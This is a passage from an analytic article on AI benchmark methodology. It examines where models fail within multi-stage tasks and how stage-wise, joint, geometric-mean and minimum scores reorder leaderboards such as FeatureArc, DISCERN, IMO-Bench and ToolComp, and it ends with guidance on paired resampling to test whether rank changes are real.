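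Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that models have trouble planning a long route as a whole, which affects their work from the start. Consistent with this, the models mostly failed by leaving out necessary actions, such as a detour to collect a key. But the fifth action on a long path may also differ in kind from the fifth on a short one, for instance if it starts a detour.

If the success curve is also accurate, some later actions on long paths must be less likely to fail than average, to offset the higher failure rate at the start. *seqBench* is therefore the best evidence here that early steps can be harder once reached, at least in long problems. It covers only one kind of artificial puzzle, and the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

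### Where robot tasks break

Agents controlling robots also tend to fail at the start of a task, but stronger agents do so less. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 hard tasks with simulated robots. In the standard version, the agent can observe the scene only through the robot's sensors and usually can't restart. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6% of the tasks.

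The researchers divided 427 of these tasks into stages, each defined by a change in the world. To put a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, the robot has to open the door, place the tomato inside and shut the door, which makes three stages. When an attempt failed, an AI agent identified the stage in which an irreversible event, such as a fall, occurred. If there was no such event, it identified the stage of the earliest mistake that the robot's agent did not correct.

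On 264 of the standard tests, models failed at one stage more often than at any other, and in 65% of these tests it was the first stage. This is partly because every attempt has to start there. The figure may also include single-stage tasks, where models can only fail at the first stage.

Weaker agents account for many of the earliest failures. On tasks with at least two stages, the five weaker agents made no progress in 44% to 64% of their failed attempts, compared with 27% to 36% for the three strongest. In one task, the robot has to put three batteries into a bin. Four of the five weaker agents failed at the first battery, while the three strongest each delivered it and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. Most failures on a benchmark can therefore come early with one generation of agents and later with the next.

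In the exam, the type of stage also seems to matter more than its place in the sequence. Stages that change a material, such as wiping, failed 66% of the time once an attempt reached them, while stages that operate a mechanism, such as opening a door, failed 20%. These types occur mostly with particular robots and sets of tasks, so the type of stage may not fully explain the difference.

Failure rates also depended on the test conditions. Agents failed assembly stages 34% of the time when they had full information about the simulation and unlimited restarts, but 80% of the time in the standard version. The failure rate for placing objects rose less, from 23% to 35%.

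Different agents also tended to fail at the same stage of a task. Among the three strongest, 56% of pairs of failures on the same test were at the same stage, compared with 31% expected by chance. The shared stage was sometimes late. In a task that requires catching a ball twice, seven of the eight agents made the first catch and then failed at the second.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because each agent attempted each test only once and AI agents assigned the failure labels. Most of the labels came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which is in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, so comparisons between agents may be biased. The researchers had also removed easy tasks, so the figures describe where agents fail on hard ones.

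### Working on the wrong problem

Some critics mean a more specific failure, in which a model misunderstands the problem and then works competently on the wrong one. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests for this with 223 workplace tasks, most of them based on real incidents.

In one task, a manager asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The documents mention that the engineer has sued a former employer and is the only person responsible for three critical systems. The plan has to work as a legal document, with goals he can meet alone. If he failed to meet an ordinary goal, such as taking part in code reviews, he could blame uncooperative colleagues in court. Every frontier model wrote an ordinary plan and scored zero.

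Each task has 15 criteria, of which five are mandatory. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and any other response scores

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g is the share of five "good-to-have" criteria that it meets and i is the share of five "ideal" ones.

The eight highest-ranked models passed the mandatory criteria on 13.9% to 27.9% of tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place. On the tasks they passed, their average scores ranged only from 76.6% to 84.1%. Maloo concludes that models differ in which problems they recognize but hardly differ in how well they carry out the work afterwards.

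The scoring formula makes the models look more alike than they are. Every passing response gets at least 40%. Of the remaining 60 points, the eight models earned between 61% and 74%, so they differed more in execution and had more room to improve than their full scores show. Responses that scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria. Each model's average also covers only the tasks it passed, which differ between models and are probably easier than the rest.

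The mandatory criteria test more than recognition. One of the five criteria covers facts stated in the documents, and others require the response to explain why an approach would fail. A model that recognized the problem but left out one required explanation would still score zero. Maloo also designed the tasks so that the obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis. The low pass rates are good evidence that models miss such traps, but they don't show how often models misread ordinary work.

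In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine problem formulation and problem solving separately. They rewrote competition and textbook-style mathematics problems as stories, in two versions. The simpler version states all the conditions, while the harder version requires the model to work some of them out. For example, instead of mentioning 25 indicator lights, the harder version might give the fact that the lights form exactly 300 different pairs.

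Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points on the simpler stories for both open and proprietary models. On the harder ones, it fell by an average of 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. On the 30 problems from AIME 2025, GPT-5 fell from 90.0% on the originals to 80.0% on the simpler stories and 66.7% on the harder ones, or three and seven fewer problems solved than on the originals. The harder version adds small calculations as well as a story, so not all of its extra drop comes from misunderstanding.

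Cao and colleagues then asked whether a correct formulation is necessary or sufficient for a correct answer. Correct formulations were much more common among the problems models solved than among all problems, so a correct formulation seems close to necessary. But it was not sufficient. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of problems correctly, and those correct formulations led to a correct answer 82.7% of the time (its sufficiency score).

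If both averages apply to the same 100 problems, GPT-5 would formulate about 19 wrongly and fail to solve about 14 of the 81 it formulated correctly. More of its first errors would therefore come from formulation, but the failure rates at the two stages would be similar: 18.6% for formulating a problem and 17.3% for solving one it had formulated correctly.

Training on the story problems improved the models' results but did not close the gap. Training a separate model only to formulate problems did not help. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't easily learn to formulate problems from paired examples alone.

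### Tasks where the later stages are harder

On other benchmarks, models do worse at later stages. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at reading diagrams and choosing equations but poor at calculating, even before any marks were deducted for earlier mistakes. In *Omanic*, the last hop was the hardest even when models were given the earlier answers. The leading models in DISCERN scored lower on forming hypotheses than on preparing data, although the marking schemes differ.

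The difference comes partly from what the benchmarks test. Maloo and Cao and colleagues made the problem itself hard to identify, while the engineering problems require exact calculations after the model finds the right equations. A developer who relied on KWBench might train a model to recognize problems better, but that training would not improve calculation, the weakest stage for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the engineering problems.

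## How much do stage-wise and joint scores change the ranking of models?

A joint score can't be higher than the average stage score, so switching to joint scores lowers nearly every model's score. The ranking changes only if some models' scores fall much further than others. On most leaderboards that allow a comparison, the strongest models stay near the top and the weakest near the bottom, but models with similar scores often change places.

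A *rank correlation* measures how far two scores put the same models in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For N models without ties, it is

1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_N²)/(N(N² − 1)),

where each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Swapping the top two of ten models, for example, gives 1 − 12/990, or about 0.99. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy.

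### When the order can flip

Suppose a task has two stages and failures at them are independent:

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Average stage score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 65% | 80% | 61.75% |
| Y | 79% | 79% | 79% | 62.41% |

X has the higher average, but Y completes slightly more tasks. If m is a model's average and g is the gap between its two stage scores, its joint score is

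(m + g/2)(m − g/2) = m² − (g/2)².

X's average is one point higher, which raises its joint score by about 1.6 points, but its 30-point gap lowers the joint score by 2.25 points. The two effects would cancel if the gap were about 25 points.

This kind of flip can happen only when the two averages are close. If X's average were more than about 2.2 points above Y's, X would have the higher joint score however uneven its stage scores were. Larger reversals are possible on tasks with more stages. Compared with a model that scores 79% at every stage, a model could have an average about 4 points higher with three stages, or 12 points higher with ten, and still have a lower joint score. To approach the ten-stage limit, a model would have to be perfect at nine stages and fail the other almost every time, which would be very unusual.

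Differences in how failures overlap can reverse larger leads. Model B in the earlier example failed a different 10 problems at each of three stages, so it averaged 90% with a joint score of 70%. Suppose model Z passes all three stages on 80 problems and fails all three on the other 20. Both its scores are 80%, so it trails B by ten points on the average and leads by ten on the joint score. Real models probably differ less in overlap than these two, since nearly every model tested in ArgGYM made errors that clustered in particular problems.

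### From the first stage to the whole feature

FeatureArc, the benchmark in which coding agents extend a feature on top of their own code, gives several scores for the same runs:

| Agent | First stage passed | New behaviour works, all stages | Whole feature passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 55.5% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 49.4% | 34.2% |
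| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 50.6% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 49.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 49.4% | 23.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 42.2% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 40.3% | 17.8% |

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between the first-stage and whole-feature scores. The table gives that value only if tied agents are ranked in the order listed. With average ranks for ties, the correlation is 0.81.

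Hunyuan 4 Preview moves the most, from a three-way tie for sixth place to third. Tencent develops this model and its Hunyuan team also built the benchmark, though the scores come from hidden tests. Hunyuan, Grok and Doubao all passed 44 of the 73 first stages, but Hunyuan completed 25 features, Grok 19 and Doubao 16. The difference arose in later stages. When every earlier stage had passed, Hunyuan passed the next one 75.0% of the time, Grok 70.9% and Doubao 60.0%.

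The first-stage score measures only one early stage, so the middle column is a fairer comparison with the whole-feature score. This column is close to an average stage score, although it leaves out the tests of older behaviour. Its rank correlation with the whole-feature score is about 0.91, higher than that of the first-stage score. It still ranks GLM-5.3 just above GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra completed 27 features and GLM completed 23. Feature length may explain part of this difference, because a feature with ten stages counts ten times in the average over stages but only once in the whole-feature score.

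### One set of level scores, three orders

DISCERN, which tests three levels of research work, has no joint score, but its main table shows the effect of changing only the scoring formula. The arithmetic mean and lowest level score below are calculated from the published level scores, while the official score is the average of the geometric means for the eight scientific tracks.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Official score | Lowest level |
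|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.6 | 78.1 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3 | 75.8 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.7 | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.8 | 62.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 36.0 |

Ranking models by the official score, a geometric mean, instead of the arithmetic mean reverses only one pair, so the rank correlation is 0.98. Opus leads Sol by 0.3 points on the arithmetic mean but trails by 0.2 on the official score because its level scores are less even. GLM-5.3 loses the most points, 2.9, because its scores vary so much between tracks, but its lead over GLM-5.2 was large enough to keep it in fifth place.

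Ranking models by their lowest level score moves Opus down much further, to sixth, a tenth of a point behind GLM-5.2. The rank correlation with the official order is still 0.86. Huang and colleagues plot a stricter version that averages the lowest level score from each track, and those averages range from 30.6 to 70.1.

Opus's fall in the ranking is weak evidence that it is the less reliable researcher. Its lowest score is for forming hypotheses, the level where a model could earn partial credit for declining to propose anything. Ranking by minimum score uses only each model's lowest-scoring level, so any flaw in how the evaluator marks that level directly affects the ranking.

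The choice of tasks affected the order of the models far more than the choice between the two means. Huang and colleagues ranked the eight models separately in each scientific track and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the tracks give the same order. For the correctness of analyses, W was 0.39. With eight tracks, that corresponds to an average rank correlation between two tracks of

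(8 × 0.39 − 1)/7, or about 0.30.

The equivalent figure for the number of tokens the models used on the same analyses is about 0.94. Some of the disagreement about correctness must be noise, because each track has few tasks. Even so, for a laboratory choosing a model for protein work, whether the benchmark's tasks resemble its own matters more than which mean the leaderboard uses.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

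IMO-Bench, by Luong and colleagues, tests mathematical answers and proofs separately. One part has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, and another has 60 problems that require a proof, half basic and half advanced. Human experts graded the proofs. Thirteen models, all from 2025, have scores on both parts, and these were the best seven on answers:

| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
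|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

Across all thirteen models, the answer ranking has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the basic-proof ranking and 0.83 with the advanced-proof ranking. Among these seven, the correlations are only 0.39 and 0.32. Grok 4 ranked second on answers but sixth on basic proofs, and o4-mini scored about two points higher than GPT-5 on answers but 21 points lower on basic proofs.

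These differences are large, but they don't all come from grading the reasoning. The proof sets use different problems, so a model may rank lower because they cover topics on which it performs poorly. Each set also has only 30 problems. On the advanced set, o3 scored 43 out of 210 points and GPT-5 scored 42, so one more point on one proof would have tied them. The Gemini models' strong results also deserve some caution, because Google used IMO-Bench while developing the Deep Think model that ranked first.

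*DAG-Math* avoids the problem of different tasks by scoring the same solutions in two ways. Zhang and colleagues compared five models on final-answer accuracy and on the perfect reasoning rate, which requires both a correct answer and that every step feeds into it. The two rankings differed on all three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. GPT-4.1 mini was fourth in accuracy each time, but had the highest perfect reasoning rate on two competitions and the second highest on the third.

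The perfect reasoning rates were all close together, so this reversal is less dramatic than it looks. On AIME, accuracy ranged from 26.5% to 52.4%, while the perfect rates ranged only from 15.8% to 20.9%. Random variation between attempts isn't the main explanation for the reversal, because four of the models kept the same order when Zhang and colleagues collected 128 attempts at each AIME problem instead of 32. Solution length is a likelier explanation. GPT-4.1 mini's correct solutions averaged 17.9 steps and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 30.2, and a solution with even one unused step doesn't count as perfect.

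The ranking also depends on which model draws the graph of the solution. In the main experiment, each model drew its own. When Zhang and colleagues had other models work out the links between steps in GPT-4.1's AIME solutions, its perfect rate fell from 16.8% to 14.7% with one model and 11.4% with another. That range is slightly wider than the gap between the best and worst of the five models. The worked examples in the prompt also affect the scores. Replacing the original examples, which came from an OpenAI model, with examples from a Gemini model raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 17.0% to 19.6%. An evaluator would need to hold both choices fixed, or vary them for every model, before treating this order as a ranking of reasoning.

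Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest process score on the ReasoningMath-Plus benchmark, at 4.89 out of 10, followed by Doubao-Seed-1.6 with 4.78 and Qwen3-Max with 4.69. Zheng and colleagues say that Gemini also ranks near the top on final answers. The benchmark's penalties for length and early errors lower some models' scores by about half a point more than others'. That difference is more than twice the 0.20-point gap between first and third place, so modest changes to the penalties could reorder the leaders.

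### Good judges of steps, poor finishers

Among benchmarks run on a large set of models, final-answer and step scores agree least in *TOOLCOMP* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), which tested tool use in 16 models from 2024. Each of its 485 tasks requires a chain of calls to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a stock-price service. The final-answer score is the share of tasks a model gets right. For the step score, the model has to pick the better of two versions of a step, a wrong one and a correction written by a person.

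The two scores have an ordinary correlation of 0.63 and a rank correlation of 0.58. OpenAI's o1-preview was first on both and the smallest Llama model was last on both. In between, several models moved a long way:

| Model | Rank on final answers | Rank on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 6 |

Nath and colleagues plausibly suggest that the step score captures information that final answers miss, but it doesn't measure the steps a model takes in its own attempts. A model can recognize a good step without being able to carry out a whole chain of them. The Llama models, for example, sometimes stopped early or called tools in the wrong format, which lowered their final-answer scores but not their step scores. The result supports the claim that judging steps and carrying them out are different skills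 more strongly than the claim that stage scores would reorder a leaderboard.

Another experiment in the same study shows why a stricter rule isn't always a better one. Nath and colleagues trained a model to score single steps and used it to pick the best of 30 attempts at each task, all by the same small Llama model. They tried four ways to turn the step scores into one score per attempt:

| Score for the attempt | Chosen attempt had the right answer |
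|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of step scores | 23.1% |

Ranking attempts by their minimum or average step score rejected those in which the model took a wrong step and then recovered. Ranking by the product of the scores favoured short attempts. The highest score tended to come from a late step, when the model was already close to a good answer. This experiment ranks attempts rather than models, but the same problem would affect a leaderboard. A rule that penalises every wrong step will place models that often correct their mistakes below models that reach fewer right answers.

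### Changing only the scoring rule

The cleanest test changes only the scoring formula and keeps the models' outputs fixed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to benchmarks in which agents try to make existing software run faster. The scores measure speed, not stages, so the study shows only how much a change of formula can by itself affect rankings.

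Eight entries appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two of these benchmarks. All eight use the same agent software, each with a different language model. Of the 28 possible pairs of entries, the two leaderboards rank 9 in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would do so for about 14 pairs. Some of the difference between the leaderboards could come from the benchmarks' different tasks.

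Under SWE-fficiency's official scoring rule, an entry's ten worst tasks, out of 498, carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Chen and colleagues rescored the results with a limit on how much a single bad task could lower an entry's score. This changed the rank of six of the eight entries and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs of entries.

When scores are combined with a harmonic mean, a single task can dominate the result. If an agent matches the target speed on 99 tasks, for a ratio of 1, and runs at a hundredth of the target speed on one other, the ordinary mean of the ratios is 0.99. The harmonic mean is 100/(99 + 100), or about 0.50, which is almost the same score an agent would get by running at half the target speed on every task. Someone who can't tolerate a disastrous slowdown may want to use the harmonic mean, but a reader who takes the leaderboard as a measure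 of typical performance will misread it.

Some of the tasks can't be used to rank models under any scoring formula. Chen and colleagues used four types of cloud machine to rerun the human-written improvements that serve as targets. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 improvements still met the benchmark's own standard for a real speed-up in every run. The typical speed-up was 0.03%, while the measured change typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between runs.

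### What a high correlation leaves out

Leaderboards usually include models of very different ability. GPT-4.1 will rank below the newest models on DISCERN under almost any sensible score, and these easy comparisons raise the rank correlation. The order of the top few models has very little effect on it. On a benchmark with 32 models, as V-REX had, reversing the top five would still leave a rank correlation of 0.99.

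The effect shows up clearly when the same comparisons cover only models that are closer together:

| Scores compared | All models | Closer group |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureArc, first stage and whole feature | 0.81 (10 agents) | 0.06 (six agents in the middle on first stages) |
| IMO-Bench, answers and basic proofs | 0.88 (13 models) | 0.03 (second to seventh on answers) |
| IMO-Bench, answers and advanced proofs | 0.83 (13 models) | −0.09 (second to seventh on answers) |
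| ToolComp, final answers and steps | 0.58 (16 models) | 0.37 (without the first and last models) |

In FeatureArc, the top two and bottom two agents rank the same on first stages as on whole features, and they account for nearly all the agreement between the two rankings. The six agents in the middle passed between 44 and 47 first stages, a range of only three tasks, and their order on first stages barely predicts their order on whole features.

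The low correlations also call for caution, because choosing models with close scores makes chance play a larger part in their order. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would typically have a rank correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45. The low correlations don't prove that the scores are unrelated among good models. They do mean that the correlation for the full list isn't evidence about the models near the top, which are the ones buyers and developers usually choose among.

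### Testing whether an order has really changed

To test whether a new score changes the order of two models, an evaluator should run both models on the same tasks and calculate the old and new scores from the same attempts. Otherwise, a change in rank may come from using different problems, as it could in IMO-Bench, or from measuring a different skill, as in ToolComp.

The evaluator can then estimate the uncertainty by resampling. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original set, and keep both models' results for each task drawn. They then recalculate the difference between the models on the average stage score and on the joint score, and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each score gives an interval for that difference. The data support a reversal in ranking if one model leads throughout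 the first interval and the other leads throughout the second. If either interval includes zero, the order on that score is unsettled.

Pairing two models' results by task matters because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. Wang and colleagues give a separate interval for each FeatureArc agent. Hunyuan's whole-feature score of 34.2% has an interval from 23.3% to 45.2%, which contains the scores of Astra, GLM, Grok and Qwen. But overlapping intervals don't show whether one agent is better than another. To tell, the evaluator needs the number of tasks where one succeeded and the other failed.

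Hunyuan completed 25 features and GLM-5.3 completed 23, a gap small enough that Hunyuan's rise past GLM into third place could easily be chance. The evidence for Hunyuan would be strongest if it had completed all 23 of GLM's features and two more. Even then, if two equally good agents differed on only two tasks, half the time one of them would complete both and the other neither.

The comparison with Doubao is more promising, because the two tied on first stages and Hunyuan completed nine more features. If Hunyuan completed every feature that Doubao did, then it completed nine that Doubao didn't, and Doubao completed none that Hunyuan didn't. Equally good agents would produce a split that uneven about once in 256 times. If they had only five completed features in common, the split would be 20 to 11, and equally good agents would produce one at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The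 published averages fit either case, so only the results for each task can show which is correct.

Some reversals are too small for any realistic benchmark to detect. Models X and Y differ by 0.66 points on the joint score. If their successes were independent, an evaluator would need roughly 42,000 tasks before the 95% interval for the difference would typically exclude zero. Models B and Z differ by ten points, so about 140 tasks would be enough. Reversals between models with nearly equal averages are easy to construct on paper but very hard to demonstrate. A reversal that comes from a large difference in how failures overlap could show up on an ordinary benchmark.

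Some FeatureArc tasks come from the same software project, and an agent that handles one project badly may fail every task from it. Sampling whole projects instead of single tasks keeps these failures together and usually gives wider, more accurate intervals. DISCERN would need to be sampled by dataset for the same reason, because many of its tasks share one.

Comparing more pairs of agents also produces more false differences. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level. An evaluator can limit these errors by naming the pairs of interest in advance or by using wider intervals. Publishing a range of plausible ranks for each agent, such as second to sixth, would also keep readers from treating a gap of two tasks as a difference in ability.
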